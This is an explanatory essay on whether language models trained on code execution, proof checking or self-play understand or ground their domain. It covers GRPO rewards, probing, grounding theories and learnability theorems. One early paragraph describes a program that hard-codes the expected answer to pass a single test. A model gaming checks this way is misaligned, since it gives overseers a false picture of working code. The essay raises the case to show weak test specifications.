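# Do AI systems trained by running code or by self-play understand their domain?

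## Training signals and the meaning of understanding a domain

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its first stage is next-token training, in which developers feed it a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. For programming and mathematics, developers usually add a stage of executable feedback, a training signal that comes from running the model's output and recording what happens. Software called an interpreter runs the model's code, or a proof checker accepts or rejects its proof. Programs that play chess or Go get a comparable signal from the rules of the game, which determine who has won.

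Training on text exposes a system to what people wrote, while an interpreter's feedback depends on what the system's code does, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. Executable feedback might therefore give a system a better grasp of its domain, and perhaps also grounding, a connection between the system's internal states and the things they are about. *CODERL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap this feedback would have to close. Next-token training fits a model to the textual patterns of code, but the correctness of code depends on what happens when it runs. Experiments can partly answer whether feedback closes the gap, but the answer also depends on what counts as understanding, since people use the word for several quite different abilities.

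### Three ways to learn about a program

Take a program of three lines:

```
x = 3
for i in range(3):
    x = 2 * x - i
```

The loop runs three times, with i equal to 0, 1 and 2. Each time it doubles x and subtracts i, so x goes from 3 to 6, then 11, then 20.

A model in next-token training receives those three lines as text. Training raises the probability it assigns to "i" after "x = 2 * x -". The numbers 6, 11 and 20 appear nowhere in the program, though they may appear in other text, such as a comment, a tutorial or a pasted interpreter session. Zhu (2026) argues in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that text is full of accounts of actions and their consequences, so a model that learns to predict text may also learn some of how the world behaves. It can learn only as much of this from text as people have written down.

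A model can also train on an execution trace, a step-by-step record of a running program's variables. For the example the trace looks like this:

| Line that runs | i | x afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | (not yet set) | 3 |
| x = 2 * x - i | 0 | 6 |
| x = 2 * x - i | 1 | 11 |
| x = 2 * x - i | 2 | 20 |

Jiang and colleagues define the meaning of a program on a given input as its execution trace, the sequence of states it passes through when run. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model, partly on traces from more than 120 million Python functions. They reasoned that a programmer has to understand "not just what code looks like but what it does when executed". The traces record the local variables around each line, with an ellipsis for unchanged values, and omit global variables and effects outside the program. The model still learns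 from these traces by predicting the next token, but an interpreter generated the text. A trace of someone else's function does not correct the model, because it would be the same whatever the model did.

The least informative training signal is a pass/fail reward, which is 1 if an output passes an automatic check and 0 if it does not. Suppose a model is asked to write a program that starts from 3 and, in each of three rounds, doubles the current number and subtracts the round number, counting rounds from 0. The check runs the program and compares the result with 20. A program that counts rounds from 1 returns 13, and one that subtracts before doubling returns 16. Both score 0, and the reward does not indicate how far off the result was or which line was wrong. A program that just says "return 20" scores 1. Tests with other starting values would catch this, so the value of the reward depends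 heavily on the specification, the statement of what a program is supposed to achieve.

### Training by pass/fail reward

A single 0 or 1 has to become an adjustment to billions of weights. One widely used method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with it and compares the model's attempts with one another. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, the checker gives each a reward, and each attempt then gets a score:

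score = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.43 if one divides by the group size, as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. A pass then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and a fail scores about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with positive scores and lowers it for the others. It also limits how far one update can go and penalizes drifting too far from a reference model. A pass scores higher when passes are rarer. If only one attempt in eight passes, it scores about +2.65.

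In the basic version, every token of an attempt gets that attempt's score. In the failed program that counted from 1, the first line, the doubling and the return statement were all fine, but they get −0.58 along with the faulty loop range. Comparing attempts within the group partly corrects this. If all eight attempts open with the same line, the positive and negative scores on it add up to zero, and if the attempts are equally long, their effects on the probability of that line cancel. The remaining training signal falls on the places where the attempts differ, including differences unrelated to the failure, such as the choice of a variable name. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of a solution separately, but this requires another model to judge the steps.

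If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula is then undefined. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, standard implementations set all the scores to zero, so the group's rewards contribute nothing to training. This kind of reward can therefore work only on problems that the model already solves some of the time. That is one reason researchers dispute whether it teaches the model anything new. They examine the question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

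The signal is crude, but it can have large effects. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 attempts per question and checked the answers by fixed rules. For code, this meant running it against prepared test cases. During training, the first-attempt accuracy of one of its models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

In self-play, a system produces its own training experience by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them. In a board game, two copies take turns moving, and the result shows whether each copy's moves led to a win. In programming, one copy could write the loop above and ask another what it returns, and the interpreter would supply the answer. Copies of equal strength tend to win some games and lose others, which helps keep the outcomes informative as the system improves.

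### Five things that understanding can mean

In the plainest sense, understanding a domain means being able to predict consequences. We can test this by giving a system a program and an input and asking for the result, preferably with a change that rules out a remembered answer. For instance, if x starts at 4, the example ends at 28. A model that predicts how a domain's state changes after an action is a world model. Zhu contrasts it with a policy, which selects the action to take. A model acts as a policy when it writes a program. Pass/fail reward trains this ability directly, and any improvement in prediction is a by-product. Language models can learn to predict execution fairly well. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reviews work since 2021 and concludes that they can model both the order in which lines run and the changing values of variables. *Debugging code world models*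 (Rahmani, 2026) found that Code World Model predicted the output correctly 85% of the time on a standard set of 800 short Python programs.

Correct predictions don't reveal how a system makes them. In the example, multiplying the starting value by eight and subtracting four always gives the right result, such as 20 from 3 and 28 from 4. A network that had found this shortcut would answer every such question without representing the 6 or the 11. In a separate sense, then, understanding means holding the domain's state internally and using it. Testing for this requires looking inside the network, with the probes and interventions described below.

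A system may also predict well in ordinary cases and badly in unusual ones. Researchers can test for this by holding the structure of a task fixed and varying something that should not matter. Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another and varied the type of data. Nested string operations are no harder for an interpreter than nested list operations. With functions on lists, sets, numbers and other non-string data, nested five deep, Code World Model got all 70 test programs right. With string functions it got only 25% right, although it averaged about 95% on the same functions one at a time. Five independent steps at 95% would still give nearly 80%, so an accumulation of small errors does not explain the fall. Rahmani traces the problem to tokens, because the same characters can split into different tokens depending on their neighbours, and each string operation can change the split.

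Carrying knowledge to new tasks is a separate ability. A person who can write a loop can normally also say what it returns or find the mistake in a faulty copy. Researchers can test a model for this by training it on one of these tasks and measuring it on another. Jiang and colleagues used GRPO to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to write programs. Its score on LeetCode programming problems rose from 12.8% to 21.1%, but its accuracy at predicting what a given program returns fell from 40.7% to 26.9%. Some of that drop may be general damage, since its score on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, also fell. Under the same training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model improved at both LeetCode (50.6% to 60.0%) and prediction (60.8% to 66.0%). A model can therefore improve at both tasks, but improvement at writing programs does not show that it has become better at predicting what they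 return.

The last sense of understanding is having states that are about something. Philosophers ask for what may be called referential grounding, which means that a state is about a thing itself and can be wrong about it, regardless of how an outside observer interprets the state. Suppose some quantity inside the network is 12 when x is 11. A test would have to show that the network is mistaken about x, rather than just in a state that a researcher has labeled "12". No agreed experiment does this, and whether correction by an environment would be enough for grounding is disputed.

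### Probes and interventions

As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small model trained to read a particular fact, such as a variable's value, from those activations. To build one for the example, a researcher would run many similar programs through the network, save the activations at a chosen point, and pair them with the true values of x from an interpreter. The researcher would then train the probe on most of the pairs and test it on the rest. Jiang and colleagues used linear regression as the probe, with activations from the last place each variable occurs in the code.

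A good result can come from the probe itself rather than from the network being tested. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the standard precautions. One is a control task, in which the researcher scrambles the labels. A probe that still scores well must be memorising, so the relevant measure is the margin between its scores on the real and scrambled labels. Another precaution is to run the same probe on a randomised version of the network, since even random activations carry a surprising amount of information about the input.

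These precautions still leave the main difficulty, which Belinkov describes as a disconnect between the probe and the network. The two are trained separately, and the probe's success shows that the activations contain information about x, but not that the network uses it to produce its answer. Belinkov cites an experiment in which a probe could learn to predict a property even though the training data made that property useless for the network's task. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, discuss a case where the probe and the output disagree. The model reads a list of pairings between names and tasks, then some distracting text, and has to say which task belongs to a given name. On trials that the open model gpt-oss-20B got wrong, a probe still recovered the right task 73% of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against concluding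 that the network "knew" the answer and then lost it, because the final scores over possible answers may still contain the information even when the top choice is wrong.

Researchers test whether a network uses what a probe finds by intervening, that is, by changing the activations and observing the output. In the example, they could take a second program that starts from 4 and runs the loop only twice, so that x takes the values 4, 8 and 15. Just before the original program's last pass through the loop, when x is 11, they would replace the activations thought to hold x with those from the end of the second program. If the network uses these activations as the value of x, it should compute 2 × 15 − 2 and answer 28, which neither program returns by itself. An answer of 20 would suggest that the network does not use them, and an answer of 15 would suggest that the swap merely copied the second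 program's result.

This is an interchange test, one of several in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings. Others check whether disabling the component ruins the behaviour (necessity), whether the component alone preserves it (sufficiency), and whether other behaviours stay the same (specificity). For necessity and sufficiency, the survey recommends comparing the results with those for random components of the same size, since almost any large disturbance will change something.

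Changing a model's activations can strongly affect what it writes next while barely affecting its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped a whole layer's activations in a small Qwen model while it reasoned in text towards an answer. After the swap, the next candidate answer that the model mentioned was the one from the donor state in 70% of cases. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

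For code, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, applied both methods to the roles that variables play, such as stepping through a predictable sequence, as i does in the example, or keeping the best value found so far. When they edited a program so that a variable lost its role, probes on five models ranked the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs. The same probes did poorly as yes-or-no detectors, giving a positive result for about 70% of the edited programs. The researchers then pushed activations along role-related directions while three of the models wrote code. This often changed the variables' roles, but it also frequently broke the program. Among the changes that left a program passing its tests, these directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones.

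## Arguments about whether correction by an environment gives symbols meaning

Long before large language models, people asked how a symbol inside a machine could be about anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. He had in mind AI programs that stored information as discrete symbols and manipulated them by rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. A programmer could take the symbol "block" to refer to a block, but the meaning then seemed to come from the programmer. Harnad asked how the symbols could have a meaning of their own.

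Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell the thought experiment that Harnad used. A learner that knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters. The learner could work out which characters tend to follow which, but apparently not what any of them stands for. A base model seems to be in a similar position, though with far more text. Feedback from running code seems to link symbols to something other than more symbols, but whether that link gives them meaning depends on what meaning requires.

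### Learning meaning from text alone

The best-known argument that text is not enough comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and the purposes for which people use them:

M ⊆ E × I

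Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The intent must concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. That something need not be physical, since Bender and Koller also allow intents about bank accounts, computer file systems and purely hypothetical worlds.

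They use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings, so its training data consist of form alone. They argue that form does not carry enough information for a system to learn which intents go with which expressions, and conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that form carries too little information, which Bender and Koller support with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building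 a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus cannot connect "rope" or "coconut" with any object, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar-looking messages. Later, when a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has no useful answer.

The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has held up poorly. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, and got nonsense, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that later models often answer questions about coconut catapults plausibly. In their retelling, A may never notice the switch, and the octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing in themselves. This preserves the claim about meaning, but only by dropping the prediction that a system which hasn't grasped meaning will answer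 badly, so good answers are no longer evidence that a system has grasped it.

Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. In one study they cite, Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another, infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart through short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not through television or radio. These findings favour interaction over passive exposure but give only limited support to the idea that feedback from running code gives symbols meaning. Children seem to benefit from joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. A code interpreter responds to a model's output but has no intentions for the model to guess.

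### Java programs and unit tests

Bender and Koller's other main example concerns code. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from inputs to outputs that it computes when it runs. By the same definition, the Python loop that turns 3 into 20 means the function 8x − 4. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They admit that the test is unfair and say that this is their point. A system that had learned the meaning of Java could execute Java programs, but nothing in this model's training data shows how.

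This definition of meaning differs from the one for English, because the intent behind an English sentence is something a speaker wants, whereas the function a program computes does not depend on what anybody wants. Executable feedback supplies what the Java model lacks, because it involves running e and recording the output. It supplies much less of what is missing for English. If a user asks an agent to delete "my old notes", running the agent's code shows which files were deleted, but not which ones the user meant. Bender and Koller do not discuss executable feedback, but their position is consistent with this conclusion. They exempt systems with training tasks beyond string prediction, and they accept that a system could learn meaning to the extent that its additional data represent the speaker's intent.

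They also make a concession about the Java case itself. As colleagues had pointed out to them, the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check what another piece returns. In Python, a test of the loop could be a single line:

```
assert run_loop(3) == 20
```

Bender and Koller agree that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such pairs of inputs and outputs, which they call "partial grounding", but only if a human developer has equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests. Otherwise, "assert" would be just another string to the learner. Computer scientists have since proved theorems about how much a learner can learn from assertions, and have tested what models learn from program text.

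Executable feedback seems to satisfy the condition in another way. The developer connects an interpreter to the training process, so a failed test changes the model's weights whether or not the model can recognise a test. On Bender and Koller's terms, a model trained by pass/fail reward should therefore have partial grounding in its programming language. The extent of that grounding depends on the tests. For example, both 8x − 4 and x + 17 satisfy the single assertion above.

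### The vector grounding problem

Language models do not manipulate symbols in Harnad's sense. They turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and transform the vectors by learned arithmetic. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how such vectors could refer to things in the world, and not merely relate to other vectors, without depending on an outside interpreter. This is the vector grounding problem. They find five different relations that researchers call grounding, which the word "dog" can illustrate:

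| Kind of grounding | What a system's representation of "dog" connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs themselves |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of how dogs look, sound and move |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation takes "dog" to mean |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, for example in a database |

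Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to further representations. Linking a word to a database entry about dogs, or to another speaker's concept of a dog, leaves open what gives the entry or the concept its meaning. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding, which ties symbols to representations of sensory input, but this doesn't explain what makes a pattern inside the system represent a dog. Relations among words are also not enough, since many different networks of words could be equally coherent, and something has to determine which of them fits the actual world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

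A thought experiment distinguishes having rich sensory data from referring to the world. Millions of people receive implants that record everything they perceive and do throughout their lives, and a model learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its representations of words would have detailed connections to sights, sounds and movements. But the model would never have interacted with anything in the recordings, and it would be trained to predict what comes next, just as a language model is. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would hold much more information about the world than text does. The execution traces used to train Code World Model are a modest real counterpart, since they also record events the model took no part in.

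Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state can refer to something only if it carries information about that thing through a causal link. Smoke carries information about fire in this way but cannot misrepresent it, so they also require a history of selection or learning that has given the state a function. For example, evolution selected some neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges and so carry information about them. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it fails to perform its function and so misrepresents the scene.

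Language models have the causal link indirectly, because the world shapes what people write and that writing shapes the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with testimony. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. The function is harder for a model to acquire, because next-token training selects states for success at predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters rank a model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the first model to score well with the second. This training favours states that help to produce true answers, so those states gain the function of tracking facts, and a false answer becomes a misrepresentation and not just an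 improbable string.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from raters' approval to truth. RLHF rewards outputs that raters are predicted to prefer, so if the raters share a false belief, training will favour internal states that track that belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system doesn't have to be accurate to represent something. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, and their internal states still represent predators. But alarm is useful to prey only because some predators are real. By the same reasoning, for a model's internal state to represent the world, truth has to account for enough of the reward to explain why training kept that state.

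### Interpreters, proof checkers and games

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) do not apply their account to interpreters or proof checkers, so what follows about those systems is inferred from the account's two requirements. They do discuss an experiment by Hill and colleagues (2020), in which an agent learned by reward in a three-dimensional virtual environment. The agent explored, looked at unfamiliar objects, and received their names as text, such as "This is a dax". After the objects had changed places, it was rewarded for carrying out instructions such as "pick up a dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière see little doubt that the agent's states refer to objects in the virtual world. Software produced both the objects and the reward, so their account evidently does not require a physical environment.

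An interpreter appears to meet the same requirements. When a model writes the doubling program, it may rely on an internal state that carries information about where Python's "range" starts counting. Attempts pass when this state leads to correct code, and attempts that count from 1 fail. Training strengthens whatever contributed to the passes, so the state persists partly because of the information it carries. If the model later miscounts a loop, it is wrong about Python and not only about what programmers usually write. Human opinion also has less influence here than in RLHF, where raters can be wrong about uranium, because the interpreter determines what the code does.

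The account requires only that later training kept the state because the information helped, not that the reward created it. A base model may already have learned from text where "range" starts. Executable feedback could therefore give a model's states a referential function even if it taught the model nothing new about programming.

A pass/fail reward leaves some doubt about what such a state refers to. Training might keep the state because it tracks how loops behave, or because it tracks what the tests check. Thorough tests make the two nearly coincide, though they can differ completely when there is only a single test. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post looking back on the paper of the same name, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a possibility that fits this case: a model may track whatever matters for prediction, reward or control, and its states may then have contents that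 match no human concept.

A model can use an environment without being trained by it. In the robotics project SayCan, a language model broke an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The model did not learn from the robot's successes and failures, so Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the robot's body grounded the model's states. The same would apply to a model that can run code but whose training ignored the results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes a similar distinction about rewards, though it uses "grounded" to describe where a reward comes from, not whether symbols refer to anything. A model may run tools during an attempt and still receive a reward that does not depend on the environment. ToolRL, for example, rewards the model for matching reference tool names and parameters.

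When a model runs code as it works, it also becomes less clear what has the content. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention systems that combine models with memory, tools and code execution. They leave open whether the content belongs to the base model, to a planning component, or to the whole loop over time.

Games are the case closest to what Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in print. They suggest, more tentatively than for RLHF, that next-token training on game records might be enough to give a network's internal states meaning. Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves, seems to have developed an internal representation of the board, which helps it predict legal moves. Self-play looks like a simpler case for their theory. In chess, a state that tracks a threatened bishop persists because it helps win games, so they would not have to explain how predicting a written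 record could give a state a function that concerns the board.

### Whether structure is enough for chess and arithmetic

Some words, such as "and", may not need to refer to anything to have meaning. "P and Q" is true exactly when both P and Q are true, and someone who uses "and" by that rule knows its whole meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations to other expressions may fix the meaning of such words, and that a model could learn those relations from text. They do not decide whether to call this referential grounding, since "and" does not name anything.

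A chess bishop resembles the word "and" in that rules determine how it is used. They specify where the bishop starts and how it moves, and a coin could replace a lost one. If the rules exhaust the meaning of "bishop", a system that has learned them from text has nothing more to learn about what the word means, and self-play can add only skill. Coelho Mollo and Millière resist the comparison, arguing that pieces, moves and positions belong to the game's own small world rather than to language, so a system's internal state can refer to them and be wrong. On both views, the meaning of chess terms depends on nothing outside chess. The views differ on whether winning and losing contribute to meaning or only to skill.

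Arithmetic is a harder case because a proof checker, which accepts a proof if every step follows the rules, responds to formulas and not to numbers. The usual first-order axioms of arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers but also of other structures that contain additional elements, so proving theorems from those axioms does not single out the ordinary numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a more general form of this difficulty, which is that some mapping between a network's states and a structured domain is so easy to find that a match in structure cannot settle what the states are about.

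People connect numbers to the world partly by counting, which a proof checker does not do. An interpreter offers a limited kind of counting, since a loop over range(3) runs three times and a list of length three has three items. Executable feedback may therefore give the symbols of arithmetic more to refer to than proof checking does. It does less to connect a variable called "temperature" to the world, because the interpreter would treat the variable the same way under any other name, and whether its value matches the temperature of a room depends on things outside the program.

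### Success without reference

Referential grounding may make no difference to what a system can do. Bender and Koller accept one version of this objection. They say that if translation models trained only on separate texts in each language became as accurate as models trained on translated examples, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The octopus that A never detects is a more extreme case. The shortcut for the doubling loop, 8x − 4, is a simpler one, because it needs no states that refer to the intermediate values. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a system's states refer to anything.

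The opposite worry is that too many systems would count as having reference. In a comment on the Coelho Mollo and Millière post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that keeps a quantity such as temperature steady by responding to the error. Engineers also choose the controller's internal states because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory may therefore imply that some very simple devices have states with content. But they never claimed that content amounts to understanding. Neurons that respond to edges, for example, do not understand edges. So even if feedback from running code grounds a model's states, this would not show that the model generalises well or can apply what it knows to new tasks.

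The concept is still useful if it helps predict something. In the same post they say that a good theory of content for neural networks should separate content from mere correlation, explain error, and help predict the effects of intervening on a network's states. Probes and interventions can address parts of this, but they do not show why training kept a state. To study that, researchers would have to follow the state through training and check whether its influence grows when, and because, it helps programs pass.

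*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) questions the view that reference is a link between one word and one thing. People usually judge whether someone is referring to Paris by how they use the name, including whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions, accept corrections and keep to the topic. Rhee calls this whole pattern, together with the memories, perceptions and descriptions that support it, a referential profile. Language models lack human-like perceptions and memories, but training on text can turn traces of human practice into stable numerical relations. Rhee concludes that the models may have a form of reference derived from human practice.

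On Rhee's account, correction by an environment would add to a profile that text had already partly supplied, rather than establish reference for the first time. A model that has read thousands of explanations of "loop" and has also had its own loops fail would have a richer profile than one that has only read the explanations. The account also makes reference a matter of degree, which fits uneven results like Code World Model's on nested functions better than a yes-or-no test would.

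### Goals and ground truth

Researchers who train systems by trial and error object to learning from text for a different reason, which is that it limits what a system can discover. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that a system that mainly imitates people will inherit their mistakes. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. They say people got beyond such ideas by testing them against the world, and that an agent without such tests will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

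Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment and reflect the consequences of an action. People can supply these rewards. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe on paper is judging in advance. Ordinary RLHF is not grounded by this standard, because raters judge an answer before anyone acts on it, yet Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it the main route to grounding. The two positions are compatible because Silver and Sutton are asking whether a reward can reveal something the rater did not know, while Coelho Mollo and Millière are asking whether training has given a state the function of tracking a fact. Training on the results of running a program can meet both conditions.

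Silver and Sutton count learning from code execution as a step toward the approach they advocate. Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. They do not treat self-play in games as the complete answer. Earlier game-playing systems discovered new strategies in chess and Go, but their methods did not carry over from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones.

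Sutton made a stronger claim in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that language models lack a model of the world and imitate people who have one. They can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. In his view, they have no goal, because predicting a token does not influence the tokens that arrive. They also have no ground truth, because nothing in their training defines the right thing to say. An agent can learn from rewards that it acted wrongly, and a system that predicts events can learn from what happens that its prediction was wrong.

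Patel objected that a model in next-token training does predict what comes next and update on surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. This distinction is fair for ordinary text, where the model is corrected against what a writer wrote. It is less convincing for an execution trace, because an interpreter produced the text, and a model that predicts the next line correctly has predicted what happens when the program runs. The model therefore has a ground truth, though it still has no goal in Sutton's sense.

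When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is different from the physical world, which has to be learned from what happens in it. He said that working out the consequences of assumptions is closer to computation or planning, and that a system doing this can have the goal of finding a proof. His objection to text prediction therefore does not apply directly to a model that trains against a proof checker. Programming seems to resemble both domains, because the rules of the language determine what a function returns, but what users do with the function has to be learned by observation.

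The fullest reply is Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, from October 2025. It describes imitation as a very short form of reinforcement learning, in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. This understates the difference, since the model's guesses during next-token training don't affect the text it sees next. Patel argues more convincingly that text prepares a model to learn from ground truth, even if it may not provide ground truth itself. Reward alone could not have trained a model to win olympiad medals or write whole applications, because the model needed human data to get started. The arithmetic of GRPO supports this, since a group of attempts that all fail contributes nothing to training.

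Go is an exception, since AlphaGo began with human games and AlphaZero with none, yet both became superhuman and AlphaZero was the stronger. A system learning by self-play can get its first success without any skill, because a game between two beginners still produces a winner, whereas a random string of characters almost never passes a test or proves a theorem. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton agrees that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but says they conflict in practice because people attached to human knowledge tend to neglect learning.

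Patel also objects that Sutton defines a world model by how it is supposedly produced instead of by what it can do. If ability is the test, a model that correctly predicts the output of most short programs has at least a partial world model, whatever it learned from.

But Patel concedes that the outcome of an attempt provides only a small, fixed amount of information, even when the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens. For a pass/fail reward, the limit is one bit, and the average is about 0.81 bits if a quarter of attempts pass. Animals learn much more from what they observe along the way. By December, Patel (2025) was arguing in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed if AI companies are really close to a human-like learner.

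Patel also notes that people build the environments in which these models train. Sutton and Javed develop this point in the Sequoia Capital interview. Sutton argues that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, and inaccurate. It will not capture the wear in a robot's motors or what is going on in another person's mind. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, points out that several self-driving car companies trained their systems mainly in simulation. Javed answers that engineers had presumably compared the simulation with the real world repeatedly and corrected it, so people were doing the learning from experience. The objection to simulation doesn't apply to chess, where a program that enforces the rules leaves nothing out, or to an interpreter that reports what a function returns. It does apply to software tests that use simulated customers, because real customers may behave differently.

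## What theorems say about meaning and world models

The philosophical arguments don't settle how much a system could learn from a given kind of evidence, but theorems can answer this for simplified learners. Some theorems are about a learner that finds out only which expressions are equal, much like someone reading unit tests. Others are about whether agents that pursue goals can succeed without a world model.

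### Learning from equality alone

Bender and Koller had conceded that unit tests might give a learner some access to meaning. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned that concession into a mathematical question. Their learner can ask whether two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a given context, meaning the text to the left and right of the expression. An assertion oracle answers:

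oracle(e, e′ | context) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in that context, and 0 otherwise

The oracle idealises the evidence in real code, where programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass. It gives the learner much better evidence than a collection of code does, because it is never wrong and the learner chooses the questions.

In this model, understanding a language means being able to emulate it. An emulator takes an expression, queries the oracle a finite number of times, and outputs a representation of the expression. A second program, the comparer, takes two representations and a context and determines whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. The comparer cannot query the oracle, so the representations must contain all the information it needs. The same emulator and comparer must work without error for every language in a class.

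Emulation is always possible if the languages are strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Sums of whole numbers have this property, since "2+6" is 8 wherever it occurs. Python does not, since x in the doubling loop is 3, 6, 11 and 20 at different points.

For a strongly transparent language, the emulator can search by brute force. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals the target. For "2+6" it gets a "no" for everything up to 7 and a "yes" at 8, and it outputs the position of "8" in the list. For "5+3" the search stops at the same position, so the comparer only has to check whether the two positions match. The search always ends because the target is on the list, but it can be very slow. With the ten digits and "+" as symbols, "999999+1" takes about 3.7 million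 queries.

The emulator ends up with a limited understanding of arithmetic. It represents 8 as a position in a list, which does not show how to add, and it has to start a new search for every new sum.

### Names whose values depend on context

Variables can make emulation impossible. To prove this, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small languages called LEQ, whose programs look like this, with any whole number in place of the 5:

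```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

M has one value within each language, but that value differs between languages and can be any whole number or infinity. Each language also contains versions of these programs that end in "print(True)". The expression "leq()" therefore equals "True" exactly when the number in the program is less than M.

Suppose that M is infinite. The emulator queries whether leq() equals True in programs with various numbers, and the answer is always yes. It can make only finitely many queries, so suppose the largest number it tried was 1,000. If M had been 1,001, it would have received the same answers and produced the same representations. The comparer must then evaluate a program that contains 2,000. Here leq() is True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001, but the comparer has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same result and is wrong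 in one of them. Trying larger numbers doesn't help, because the same argument works with a larger finite M.

These programs are easy to run for someone who knows M. Emulating them without that knowledge is difficult because the numbers have no upper limit and no errors are allowed. If no program contained a number above a million, a binary search would find M in about 20 questions. An emulator that assumed M was infinite after a thousand positive answers might also do well on the programs people write. Merrill and colleagues leave such approximate emulation to future work.

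### What running the code would add

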